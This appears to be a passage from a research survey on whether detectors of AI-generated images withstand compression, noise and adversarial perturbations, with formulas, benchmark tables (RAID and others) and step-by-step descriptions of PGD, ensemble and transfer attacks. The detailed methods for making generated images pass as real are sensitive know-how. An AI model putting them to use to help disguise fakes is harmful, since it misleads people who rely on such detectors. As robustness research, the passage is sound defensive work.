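Real detectors aren't linear, though Eddoubi and colleagues' random-noise control also showed a wide gap between the effects of coordinated and random changes. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) raises a more direct objection. Its method divides a line through the space of images into the segments on which a network is exactly linear. These segments were more densely packed along attack directions than along random ones, the opposite of what Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation assumes, so exact linearity can't be the reason for adversarial examples. But a boundary made of many small pieces can still be roughly flat overall, which is all the half-space formula requires, and Ford and colleagues' measurements suggest that it often is.

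### A possible shared cause

The geometry doesn't explain why a detector's boundary should run so close to ordinary images. One explanation is that training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that a slight change can destroy. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, made this idea precise. Let $y$ be +1 for a generated image and −1 for a real one, and let a feature $f$ be any function that turns an image into a number. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

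$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has applied the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. One example is the checkerboard's strength minus the threshold of 1 level. This feature equals +1 for generated images and −1 for real ones, so it predicts the label perfectly. But an attacker with a budget of 8 levels can change it to −7 for generated images and +7 for real ones.

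JPEG compression at quality 50 would defeat this detector too, but only by erasing the pattern, which makes generated images pass as real. An attacker can also add the pattern to a photograph so that the detector flags it as generated.

To test whether real classifiers use features like this, Ilyas and colleagues added a small adversarial perturbation to each training image so that an ordinary network would assign it to a different, randomly chosen class. They then labelled the image with that class. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person, since an image that still showed a dog might be labelled "cat". A new network trained on these images still classified 63% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Only the perturbations usefully linked the images to their labels, so they must have contained patterns that also predict the class in ordinary images.

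A second experiment used training images rebuilt to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network relied on. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a network with considerable adversarial robustness. This suggests that the vulnerability comes partly from the data and can shrink when the fragile features are absent. The theory also explains transfer attacks, because networks trained separately on similar data are likely to learn the same fragile features. Of five network designs, those that learned best from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by perturbations computed on another network.

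Adversarial perturbations and ordinary processing can both alter the fine detail that networks use to recognise images. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained networks on ImageNet photographs from which they had removed everything but the finest patterns. The networks still recognised more than half of the images, although people could barely see these patterns. Adversarial perturbations against ordinarily trained networks were also concentrated in fine patterns. Blur and JPEG compression weaken these patterns too.

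All these experiments used object classifiers. Detectors are, if anything, more likely to depend on fragile features, because a good generator leaves few obvious differences to learn from. Some results for detectors fit this account. In *RA-Det* (2026), mild compression and blur reduced the performance of NPR and FerretNet, which look for local artefacts, more than that of Ojha and colleagues' CLIP-based detector. *DailyBench* (2026), a benchmark of images from recent generators, attributes detectors' losses under blur to their dependence on texture. These comparisons support only half of the argument, because they don't test whether the same detectors are also easier to attack.

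Even for ordinary classifiers, the link between non-robust features and sensitivity to routine processing is mostly inferred. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) notes that no earlier work had explicitly modelled such features to explain robustness to corruptions. Non-robust features also don't account for every attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", which exploit one network's blind spots without adding or removing any predictive pattern. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such bugs exist. A detector that stopped relying on faint traces could therefore become robust to compression and still have bugs an attacker could exploit.

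### Compression is not random noise

The half-space formula applies only to noise that is equally likely to point in any direction. JPEG compression gives each image one fixed result at a given quality setting, so there is no error rate to put into the formula. The direction of the change also depends on the image, and it may be closely related to what the detector measures.

This affects how much a failure reveals. For a linear detector, let $\theta$ be the angle between the change $T(x) - x$ and the most direct route to the boundary. If the transformation flips the verdict, then

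$$d(x, E) \le \lVert T(x) - x\rVert \cos\theta.$$

For a change in a random direction, $\cos\theta$ is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 1/443. If a typical random change of length 11.1 flipped the verdict, the nearest error would be within about 0.025. Compression can be much better aligned. Suppose it completely removes the checkerboard in the earlier example and changes the image by 11.1 in total. The part of the change that removes the pattern has length 3.5, so $\cos\theta$ is about 0.31. The bound is then 3.5, and the true distance is 1.7. A failure under compression is still evidence of a nearby error, but a failure under random noise of the same length suggests a closer one.

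This detector would pass a Gaussian noise test almost perfectly. Even at $\sigma = 0.1$, the noise changes the measured strength by only about 0.06 levels (one standard deviation), while the margin is 1 level, or 17 standard deviations. But the detector would fail under compression, and it would miss any generated image whose values someone had shifted by just over one level.

Compression also adds patterns to an image. *FAIR* (2026) presents a training method meant to make detectors rely less on local texture. The method raised the accuracy of one detector, PatchCraft, by 18.55% at JPEG quality 95, but made it worse than the original at quality 50. *FAIR* attributes this to the visible edges that heavy compression creates between 8-by-8 pixel blocks. If so, a detector could fail at low quality because of these added edges rather than because compression removed a faint trace.

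The test data can distort the result too. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) examined a reconstruction-based score whose AUROC rose when the images were compressed to JPEG quality 50, partly because the real images were already JPEGs. Saving every image at quality 95 before compressing it to quality 50 halved the increase, from 0.022 to 0.011. The remaining increase came almost entirely from one older generator, BigGAN, whose enlarged low-resolution images became much easier to detect after compression. Neither effect shows how easily a small, deliberate change could alter the score.

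A detector can also fail because a transformation changes the pixel values a lot. If a photograph's pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, reducing its contrast by a fifth changes them by a root mean square of 0.05. For a 256-by-256 image, this is a Euclidean distance of 22, well beyond the 13.9 that a budget of 8/255 allows. The detector's score might change gradually over that distance, with no misclassified images close to the original. Testers can partly guard against this by reporting the size of the change along with the failure rate.

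### Passing a noise test proves little

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) measured how badly random testing can miss nearby errors. They attacked image classifiers and recorded the length of the smallest successful perturbation for each picture. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each picture where the attack had succeeded, and counted the pictures where at least one of these fooled the classifier. The table shows results on test images. Each CIFAR-10 network distinguished two classes, and the figures are medians over several pairs of classes.

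| Classifier | Values per image | Images that the attack fooled | Of these, images that random noise up to 10 times as long also fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | 90% | 41% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94% | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97% | 1.4% |

Random noise up to five times as long as the attack caused errors on only 2.6% of the CIFAR-10 images. On the larger ImageNet pictures, even noise ten times as long rarely caused errors. This is consistent with the gap between random and worst-case changes growing in high dimensions. Sutton and colleagues prove that, near a flat boundary, the chance that a random change causes an error shrinks exponentially with the number of input values.

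The noise caused errors more often than it would have if the boundary were flat and at the attack's distance. On the ImageNet images, the noise would have had to land almost 39 standard deviations from its average to cross such a boundary. Either the attack had not found the nearest errors or the boundary bends towards the image in places. In either case, the distance to an attack is a poor guide to the error rate under noise.

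Tests with more varied corruptions can also miss the weakness. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports an experiment with image classifiers whose internal representations had to pass through a bottleneck of varying width. As the bottleneck narrowed, accuracy under 15 common corruptions fell from 77% to 50%, and accuracy on clean images fell too. Adversarial robustness was close to its minimum at every width, so the networks that coped best with common corruptions were no safer against attack. However, with so little variation in adversarial robustness, the experiment had little chance of detecting a relationship between the two kinds of robustness.

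### Are the two kinds of robustness independent?

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) most directly challenge a connection between the two kinds of robustness in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* They trained networks to classify ImageNet photographs into five groups of animals and scored robustness as accuracy on altered images divided by accuracy on clean ones. Training one network on ten ordinary perturbations, including noise, blur, rotation and contrast changes, raised its average score on these from 0.85 to 0.97. But under a white-box attack with projected gradient descent, it scored 0.01, compared with 0.00 for the standard network.

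Four other networks trained on adversarial perturbations. Under the same attack they scored between 0.27 and 0.42, yet their average on the ordinary perturbations hardly differed from that of the standard network. Laugros and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. Their individual scores show something less simple:

| Ordinary perturbation | Standard network | Four adversarially trained networks |
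|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.91–0.96 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.91–0.94 |
| Loss of contrast | 0.87 | 0.73–0.78 |
| Colour change | 0.72 | 0.61–0.69 |
| Shift in position | 0.89 | 0.81–0.83 |
| Average of all ten | 0.85 | 0.84–0.85 |

Adversarial training helped considerably with noise and blur but did harm with some other changes, and the average hides both effects. Yin and colleagues' explanation is that adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to fine patterns, which noise and blur affect most, and more dependent on coarse ones, which a loss of contrast affects. The lower scores for contrast and position don't contradict the distance bound, because these changes can move an image much further than the attacks in the study did.

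Laugros and colleagues also excluded JPEG compression, the transformation that matters most for detectors. They considered it too mild because the standard network kept more than 97% of its accuracy under it. But recognising an animal depends largely on shapes that survive compression, while many detectors look for traces that compression destroys. We therefore can't assume that the independence result applies to detectors.

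Laugros and colleagues asked whether training against one kind of change improves robustness to the other. Even if the two kinds of robustness are independent in this sense, the distance bound can still hold, because it concerns a single trained detector. Any harmless change that fools that detector is also available to an attacker with a large enough budget.

### Which conclusions a failed or passed test allows

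In AIGIBench, SAFE detected none of the generated images after JPEG compression at quality 50, so its adversarial robustness on those images is zero under a Euclidean budget that covers this compression. Under the same budget, the robustness of Ojha and colleagues' CLIP-based detector is at most 33%, but it could also be zero because the test gives no lower limit. These results therefore don't show that the CLIP-based detector is harder to attack.

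By the same reasoning, a detector that passes a compression test with a score of 97% could still have an adversarial robustness anywhere from 0 to 97%. Conversely, a detector that withstood every change within some budget would also withstand every transformation within that budget, so testers could skip those transformations and would only need to test larger ones separately. Only measurements of both on the same detectors can show whether detectors that do badly under compression also tend to do worse under attack.

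## How do detectors fare against deliberately crafted perturbations?

An attacker with full access to a detector can nearly always defeat it. In RAID, the benchmark by Eddoubi and colleagues, perturbations of at most 16/255 per pixel value reduced the AUROC of five of seven detectors to 0.00, which means that practically every generated image scored below every real one. When attackers must compute their perturbations on other detectors, the results range from almost no effect to almost complete success, depending largely on how closely those detectors resemble the target.

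### How the search for an error works

Let $y$ be 1 for a generated image and 0 for a real one. The loss $L$ measures how wrong a detector's score is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, equals $-\log f(x)$ for a generated image and $-\log(1 - f(x))$ for a real one. A generated image that scores 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that scores 0.1 has a loss of 2.3. Training changes the detector's parameters to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the image to raise it:

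$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

Nobody can solve this exactly for a large neural network, so experimenters approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Calculate the gradient, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each pixel value on the loss.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
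4. Cut back any total change that exceeds $\epsilon$, and any pixel value outside the valid range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Leaving out the limit on valid pixel values, one round is

$$\delta_{k+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta} L\big(f(x+\delta_k), y\big)\Big).$$

If a detector's score were linear, a single step of size $\epsilon$ would be the best possible attack. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method takes only this step. A neural network's gradient changes as the image changes, so PGD takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. With a budget of 8 levels and steps of 2.55, a pixel value that always moves the same way reaches its limit on the fourth step, so later steps affect only values whose best direction has changed.

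PGD can miss errors, and its settings affect how many it finds. Eddoubi and colleagues varied the step size at a budget of 8/255 while attacking the same detectors. Steps of 2.55 levels lowered AUROC by 64.8% on average, but steps of 12.75 levels, which exceed the whole budget, lowered it by only 40.1%. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 30 changed the result by less than five percentage points.

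An attack's starting point can also affect how often it succeeds. In *Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Image Detection*, Diao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) attacked two detector designs, each trained on two datasets. Their iterative attack fooled the detectors on 66.2% of images when it started from the original image and on 93.1% when it started from a random point nearby. They attribute the difference to gradient masking. The gradient is almost zero close to the original image, so the attack has little to guide it even though a perturbation within the budget would fool the detector. Testing only from the original image would have greatly overestimated these detectors' robustness.

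### What full access achieves

*Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020) was the first study of crafted perturbations against detectors of generated images. With full access to a leading detector, Carlini and Farid reduced its AUROC from 0.95 to 0.0005, so a generated image outscored a real one in only about one pair in 2,000. With perturbations computed on a surrogate model, they reduced it to 0.22.

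Newer designs have done no better against white-box attacks. *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection* (De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues, 2024) tested four convolutional networks and four detectors built on CLIP. Three attacks that compute a new perturbation for each image succeeded every time on all eight. A fourth, which adds the same pattern to every image, succeeded on more than 70% of images. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors of manipulated and generated faces. With perturbations limited to 8/255, their two attacks made the detectors miss 99.8% and nearly 100% of the fakes they had caught before the attack.

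With success rates this high, white-box tests at the usual budgets can't rank detectors. Differences appear only at smaller budgets or with less access.

### How RAID measures transfer

Most operators of commercial detectors keep the parameters secret, so an attacker needs perturbations that transfer. Eddoubi and colleagues built RAID as a ready-made collection of such perturbations. They started with 4,800 real photographs from the web and used the captions as prompts for four text-to-image models (Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.1 and XL, and DeepFloyd IF), which produced 19,200 images. They saved these in the same formats and at the same compression strengths as the real photographs, so that detectors could not use file format to tell them apart.

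The dataset contains 216,000 adversarial images, made by perturbing all 24,000 images with three attack algorithms at three budgets (8/255, 16/255 and 32/255). The results below are from the PGD images unless another attack is named.

The perturbations target seven detectors at once. Three are already familiar: Wang and colleagues' convolutional network, Cavia and colleagues' patch-based detector, and Ojha and colleagues' linear classifier on CLIP features. Corvi and colleagues' detector is a version of Wang's that keeps full resolution in its first layer. Koutlis and Papadopoulos extended Ojha's method with features from CLIP's intermediate layers. Chen and colleagues trained the last two on images that a diffusion model had reconstructed, one using ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and the other using CLIP.

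Several of these detectors worked poorly on the unaltered images. Wang's had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, so it had no detection ability for an attack to reduce. Eddoubi and colleagues therefore retrained four of the seven on data of the same kind, which raised Wang's AUROC to 0.99 and Cavia's from 0.45 to 0.84.

To attack $M$ surrogates together, they maximise the average loss:

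$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} L\big(f_m(x+\delta),\, y\big).$$

The sign of each pixel's change depends on the sum of the surrogates' gradients, so a pattern that misleads several surrogates has more influence than a pattern that misleads only one. The main experiment tested each of the seven detectors on perturbations computed from the other six.

The table gives results at 16/255 on 5,000 images. "Loss" is the fall in AUROC as a percentage of its value on unaltered images.

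| Detector | Main component | White-box AUROC | Loss from a single surrogate (weakest to strongest) | Loss from the other six together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Convolutional network | 0.00 | 3.6–99.3% | 73.5% |
| Corvi | Convolutional network | 0.00 | 3.6–93.3% | 87.0% |
| Chen (ConvNeXt) | Convolutional network | 0.03 | 5.9–90.8% | 78.2% |
| Cavia | Convolutional network on small patches | 0.00 | 27.8–59.4% | 54.7% |
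| Ojha | CLIP | 0.00 | 3.4–91.6% | 86.5% |
| Koutlis and Papadopoulos | CLIP | 0.05 | 18.5–95.4% | 94.3% |
| Chen (CLIP) | CLIP | 0.00 | 0.6–95.3% | 97.6% |

For six of the seven detectors, attacks built on the best single surrogate did more damage than attacks built on an ensemble of all six surrogates. But with the ensemble, the attacker doesn't need to know which surrogate is best. A badly chosen surrogate lowered the AUROC of most detectors by less than 6%, while the ensemble always lowered it by at least half.

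Under white-box attack, the AUROC of Koutlis and Papadopoulos's detector rose from 0.03 at a budget of 8/255 to 0.05 at 16/255 and 0.07 at 32/255. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so an ideal attack would never become weaker as the budget grew. The ten-step search must therefore have missed better perturbations at the larger budgets.

### Could any noise of this size do the same?

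A random-noise control by Eddoubi and colleagues rules out the possibility that perturbations as large as 16 levels work simply by degrading the image. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation equal to the budget, clipped to the same limit, lowered AUROC by only 9.8 to 15.9% on average. Leave-one-out perturbations lowered it by 64.8% at 8/255, 78.7% at 16/255 and 86.8% at 32/255.

The noise control matches the adversarial perturbations in the largest change to any pixel value, but not in Euclidean length. Clipping the noise reduces its root-mean-square size to about 0.72 of the budget, while an adversarial perturbation can use the full budget at every pixel. This difference in size can't explain the gap. At 32/255 the noise has a root-mean-square size of about 23 levels, more than any perturbation at 16/255 can have, yet it reduced AUROC by at most 15.9%.

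### Why perturbations transfer between some detectors and not others

In a linear example, an attack can transfer between two detectors that have little in common. Suppose each detector computes a weighted sum of the same 196,608 pixel values, with weights of equal size but mixed signs. A perturbation computed on the surrogate moves each value according to the sign of the surrogate's weight. If the target's weight has the same sign for a share $p$ of the values, the target's score shifts by $2p - 1$ times as much as in a white-box attack. With 60% agreement, the shift is 20% of the white-box shift, or about 89 times the typical effect of random changes of the same size. Even 51% agreement gives about nine times the typical effect of random changes.

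Perturbations transfer between real detectors that rely on the same image patterns. In RAID, transfer largely followed the type of network. Perturbations computed on one CLIP-based detector lowered the AUROC of the other two by at least 77.6%, but that of Wang's and Corvi's detectors by at most 5.5%. Perturbations computed on Corvi's detector lowered the AUROC of Wang's by 99.3%, and those computed on Wang's lowered that of Corvi's by 93.3%. Neither set lowered the AUROC of Ojha's and Chen's CLIP-based detectors by more than 9.9%.

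De Rosa and colleagues found that a likely reason is the difference in scale between the perturbations.Perturbations computed against convolutional networks consist mainly of medium-fine to fine patterns, while those computed against CLIP-based detectors are mainly coarser. The CLIP perturbations also have a cross-shaped frequency spectrum because CLIP's network divides an image into blocks of 14 or 16 pixels. When the researchers removed fine detail from the images, a CLIP-based detector performed best at a cutoff that had already removed much of what a comparable convolutional network relied on. Noise in the fine detail therefore disturbs convolutional detectors much more than CLIP-based ones.

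The type of network only partly explains how well perturbations transfer. Perturbations from Corvi's detector lowered the performance of Chen's ConvNeXt detector by 90.8%, but perturbations from Chen's lowered that of Corvi's by only 7.7%, although both are convolutional networks. De Rosa and colleagues also found that perturbations from a group of convolutional networks, including Corvi's, transferred poorly to Wang's design, whereas Eddoubi and colleagues found almost perfect transfer. De Rosa and colleagues suggest that Wang's design is less sensitive to fine patterns because it shrinks the image in its first layer. The two studies also used different training images and perturbation sizes, and either difference might explain the conflict.

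#### Separating the network from its training

Detectors of the same type usually share pretraining or training images as well as a design. RAID's three CLIP-based detectors all start from CLIP's pretraining, and the retrained versions of Wang's and Corvi's detectors learned from the same images. Mamede and colleagues designed their 60 detectors to separate these factors. They combined six backbones (the networks that turn an image into features), two kinds of pretraining (on ImageNet photographs or on face recognition) and five sets of fakes.

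They perturbed 2,000 fake faces against each detector at 8/255 and tested them on all the others. One attack was a version of AutoAttack, a standard suite that includes a self-tuning form of PGD. The other, CW-EOT, is designed to make the detector it targets wrong by a set margin, even after small random rotations, shifts and added noise. The table shows how much more often perturbations succeeded when the two detectors shared a property than when they didn't, with the other relevant properties held fixed.

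| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | +22.3 points | +13.5 points |
| Same pretraining | +9.4 points | +21.3 points |
| Same training fakes | +3.2 points | +19.0 points |
| Same broad type, different backbone | +3.7 points | +7.1 points |

When backbones differed, attacks transferred only slightly better between detectors of the same broad type, convolutional or transformer. The strong transfer within RAID's groups may therefore come more from shared pretraining and training images than from network type. The effect of shared training fakes under CW-EOT also fits Ilyas and colleagues' theory that separately trained networks learn the same fragile features from similar data. But Mamede and colleagues trained each combination only once and used only faces, so the exact values may not carry over to other detectors.

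#### When a failed transfer means little

CLIP-based detectors look robust if the surrogate is a convolutional network. Diao and colleagues used a stronger attack of their own to compute perturbations on Wang's design, then tested them on Ojha's detector. It passed only 1.7% of the generated images as real but wrongly flagged 31.5% of the real ones. De Rosa and colleagues saw the same asymmetry. Against these detectors, a convolutional surrogate does little to help an attacker hide a fake and somewhat more to help discredit a real photograph. In RAID, however, where the surrogates included two other CLIP-based detectors, Ojha's detector lost 86.5% of its AUROC.

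Averages over surrogates can be just as misleading. In Mamede and colleagues' experiment, perturbations crafted on another detector succeeded 7.2% of the time on average with AutoAttack and 19.5% with CW-EOT. When they instead counted the images that at least one surrogate could disguise, the average was 96.4%. It was still 64.5% after they excluded every surrogate that had the target's backbone or had seen all of the target's training fakes.

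These higher figures are upper bounds because, even with the exclusions, each image had 60 or 80 chances to fool the target, depending on the target's training data. An attacker would need feedback from the target to know which attempt had worked. Still, a detector that resists attacks crafted on one surrogate, or on most of them, may be easily fooled by attacks crafted on another.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the detector was already failing. Diao and colleagues trained a detector of Wang's design on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images and attacked it with perturbations from a transformer. The success rate was 44.2% on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and matching real ones, but only 5.0% on a test set with images from another generator, ADM. The detector had caught 1.2% of the ADM images before the attack, and the perturbations made it miss all of those. The overall rate was low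 because the attack rarely made the detector flag real images. Diao and colleagues recommend testing robustness only on images that a detector can classify well.

### Detectors that played no part in building RAID

The leave-one-out results may overstate how well the perturbations transfer, because most of the seven detectors are closely related to at least one of the other six. Eddoubi and colleagues therefore tested five recent detectors, trained independently by other teams, on the finished dataset. The table shows the results at 16/255, and its last column shows how much of each detector's advantage over guessing (AUROC minus 0.5) was lost.

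| Detector | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, perturbed | Loss | Advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.78 | 0.60 | 22.1% | 64% |
| Effort | 0.70 | 0.56 | 20.0% | 70% |
| DDD | 0.89 | 0.67 | 24.9% | 56% |
| OmniAID | 0.78 | 0.15 | 81.1% | All |
| DDA | 0.93 | 0.34 | 62.9% | All |

OmniAID and DDA failed completely, scoring most generated images below real ones. The other three detectors each lost more than half of their advantage over guessing, though their losses look moderate as percentages of AUROC. Effort's advantage was already small before the perturbations.

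It is less clear that the perturbations' design caused these three losses. The noise control covered only the seven surrogate detectors, whose AUROC fell by up to 15.9% under random noise. Losses of 20 to 25% are not much larger, and a detector unusually sensitive to noise could have lost as much even if the perturbations did not transfer. The same doubt applies to four simple classifiers that Eddoubi and colleagues trained on other pretrained networks, which lost 12.6 to 27.7%. Running the noise control on these nine detectors would show whether the design caused their losses.

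In a small trial with 50 generated images, the commercial detector Sightengine detected 66% of the unaltered images but none of those with RAID's perturbations. The detection rate of a second service, HIVE, fell from 60% to 44%.

Some of RAID's choices make the attack weaker than it could be. The Common Weakness Attack, an algorithm designed for transfer, lowered AUROC on the seven surrogate detectors by 85.7% on average at 8/255, compared with 70.6% for PGD. The difference nearly vanished at 32/255. Attackers could also include detectors that RAID had to leave out because PGD needs a gradient through every step of the calculation.

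Other choices limit how far the results apply to pictures online. All the images are 256-by-256 crops. Four of the seven surrogates use only the central 224 by 224 pixels, so the perturbation in the outer border depends only on the other three. The two larger budgets, which Eddoubi and colleagues recommend for testing, distort the images substantially, and a person might notice. The perturbations also reach the detector exactly as computed, and they were not designed to survive later compression or resizing.

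### Detectors without a trained classifier

PGD can attack reconstruction-based detectors such as AEROBLADE even though they have no classifier to probe. Their score is differentiable, so PGD can increase the reconstruction error just as it increases a classifier's loss.

Demchenko and colleagues tested two attacks. One changes the image so that its compressed form moves as far as possible from the original's. The other directly increases the difference between the image and its reconstruction, measured with LPIPS, a similarity score based on neural-network features. They attacked 300 generated images from Midjourney, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and compared them with 100 unaltered photographs.

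Perturbations computed without reference to a particular detector generally lowered the AUROC of three detectors to 0.5 or less, at budgets of only 3/255 or 4/255. All three detectors received the same perturbed images. AEROBLADE uses the plain reconstruction error. HFI subtracts the error of a blurred copy, which isolates the contribution of fine detail. RDD also compares the image with a rotated copy, because rotation makes generated images harder to reconstruct but hardly affects real ones. RDD was slightly more robust than the other two.

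Perturbations computed on the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 or FLUX also remained effective against detectors that used one of the other two autoencoders. This matters for images from proprietary generators such as Midjourney, because an attacker may not have the generator's autoencoder.

By contrast, RDD's optional second score became better at identifying perturbed images as the perturbations grew. This score measures how accurately a diffusion model can process the compressed image, and perturbed images are unlike anything the model has learned. Including the score improved RDD's overall result considerably against the first attack but much less against the second. However, neither attack targeted this score, and an attacker who knew about it could include it in the objective.

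#### Training a classifier on the reconstruction error

Other detectors compute a reconstruction error and then train a classifier on it. *Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi et al., 2026) tested two of these, DIRE and LaRE², alongside AEROBLADE. DIRE uses a diffusion model to turn an image into noise and back, and its classifier examines the difference at every pixel. LaRE² adds noise to the compressed image once and measures how well the model predicts that noise. The team prepared a version of each detector for each of four generators and tested it on 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images per generator. White-box attacks at 8/255 reduced the accuracy of all twelve versions to nearly zero.

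Jiang and colleagues explain this by the faintness of the reconstruction error. They measured how much a perturbation changes the error pattern $\phi(x)$ relative to its original size:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\lVert \phi(x+\delta) - \phi(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert \phi(x)\rVert_2}.$$

For DIRE, $\rho$ averaged about 0.9, so the perturbation's change to the pattern was nearly as large as the original pattern. The values for LaRE² were lower. In most cases, white-box perturbations changed the pattern most, followed by perturbations transferred from a version trained for another generator, then random noise within the same limit. A detector that relies on a small difference between an image and its copy can tolerate little change to that difference, whatever method it uses to classify the image.

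Perturbations computed on ordinary classifiers also affect AEROBLADE and DIRE. Using Wang's design as the surrogate, Diao and colleagues lowered AEROBLADE's average precision from 0.80 to 0.43 and DIRE's from 1.00 to 0.41.

The evidence on transfer between reconstruction-based detectors is harder to interpret. When Jiang and colleagues computed perturbations on one detector and tested them on another, the target's accuracy averaged between 49% and 52%. The targets scored about 50% on a balanced test because they put nearly every image, real or generated, into the same category, not because they guessed at random. If that category is "real", nearly every fake gets through, and if it is "generated", the detector catches nearly every fake but also flags nearly every photograph.

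Whether a detector errs toward "real" or "generated" may depend on how it treats unfamiliar input. Given images of random noise, AEROBLADE classified them all as real, while DIRE trained on ADM images classified them all as generated. We therefore can't tell from an accuracy of 50% whether a transferred perturbation would hide a fake. With random noise at the same limit, accuracy was about 85% for DIRE and about 75% for LaRE² on FLUX images, so in those cases the perturbation's design caused the collapse.

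## Do the same detectors fail both tests?

A detector can withstand heavy processing and still fail completely under attack. Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2026) tested Ojha and colleagues' CLIP-based detector against both in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*. The detector's AUROC stayed at about 0.90 after they blurred, shrank and compressed the images and added noise, but perturbations computed on three other detectors reduced it to 0.00.

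It is less clear whether detectors that do badly on processed images also tend to do worse under attack. In Mavali and colleagues' results, this depends on the attack and the strength of the processing. Guo and colleagues found that detectors ranked largely the same on both tests, but mainly because watermark detectors did better than passive ones on both.

### Four detectors with and without attack and processing

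Mavali and colleagues tested four designs that also appear in RAID. Two of them, Ojha and colleagues' UnivFD and the CLIP version of Chen and colleagues' detector, use the same CLIP network. The other two, Corvi and colleagues' detector and the ConvNeXt version of Chen's, are convolutional networks. All four were trained to recognise the same generator, using the same collection of Stable Diffusion 1.4 images.

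The test set had 1,500 images, drawn equally from three sources. Half of the images were real. Synthbuster supplied Stable Diffusion 1.4 images and uncompressed photographs. The second source, Chameleon, contains generated images that people had mistaken for photographs. The third combined images from GPT-4o with photographs from Synthbuster.

The team tested each detector on images that were unaltered, processed, perturbed, or perturbed and then processed. Medium processing, meant to imitate a social media upload, shrinks an image to 75% of its size and saves it as a JPEG at quality 50. Heavy processing blurs the image, halves its size, compresses it at quality 20 and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 25 levels.

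They used five attacks, all with a budget of 8/255:

- The single-surrogate attack runs PGD on one of the other detectors.
- The ensemble attack runs PGD on all three other detectors together.
- The diverse input attack does the same, but randomly resizes or pads the image at each step.
- The universal attack adds one fixed pattern to every generated image and another to every real one.
- The query attack estimates the gradient from the target's answers to at most 500 queries.

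The table shows AUROC averaged over the four detectors and three sources.

| Attack | No processing | Medium processing | Heavy processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Query | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Single surrogate | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Universal | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Ensemble | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Diverse input | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.44 |

Every attack on unprocessed images lowered the average more than heavy processing alone did. The query attack, the weakest of the five, lowered it to 0.65, compared with 0.67 for heavy processing. It also changed the images much less than the other attacks did. Its average PSNR was 49.5 decibels, which corresponds to a change of less than one level per pixel value, compared with about five levels for the ensemble attack.

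The study is inconsistent in two places. Its text describes the detectors as only slightly affected by processing, but its results show one of them falling from 0.86 to 0.47. Its summary table also gives averages of 0.00, 0.16 and 0.50 for the ensemble attack at the three levels of processing, while the detailed results average 0.14, 0.43 and 0.54. The study's text follows the detailed results, and the table above uses them. On unprocessed images, most of the gap must come from Corvi's detector, because the detailed results put it at 0.50 and an average of 0.00 requires all four detectors to be near zero. The lower average could arise if the ensemble included the target detector, but the attack would then no longer be a transfer attack.

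### Why processing weakens both the detector and the attack

Processing moved the average AUROC closer to 0.5, from 0.88 to 0.67 without an attack and from 0.14 to 0.54 under the ensemble attack. Both changes probably occurred because shrinking and compression remove fine patterns, and the generator's traces and the perturbation both consist largely of such patterns.

A perturbation also depends on the exact position of each change. Resizing mixes neighbouring pixels, so increases in some values cancel decreases in others. JPEG compression then rounds away part of what is left.

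The higher AUROC under attack is still only 0.54, little better than guessing, so it doesn't mean the detectors recovered. We can measure how much damage the attack itself still did by comparing AUROC on perturbed and unperturbed images after the same processing. For the ensemble attack, the difference was 0.74 without processing, 0.37 after medium processing and 0.13 after heavy processing.

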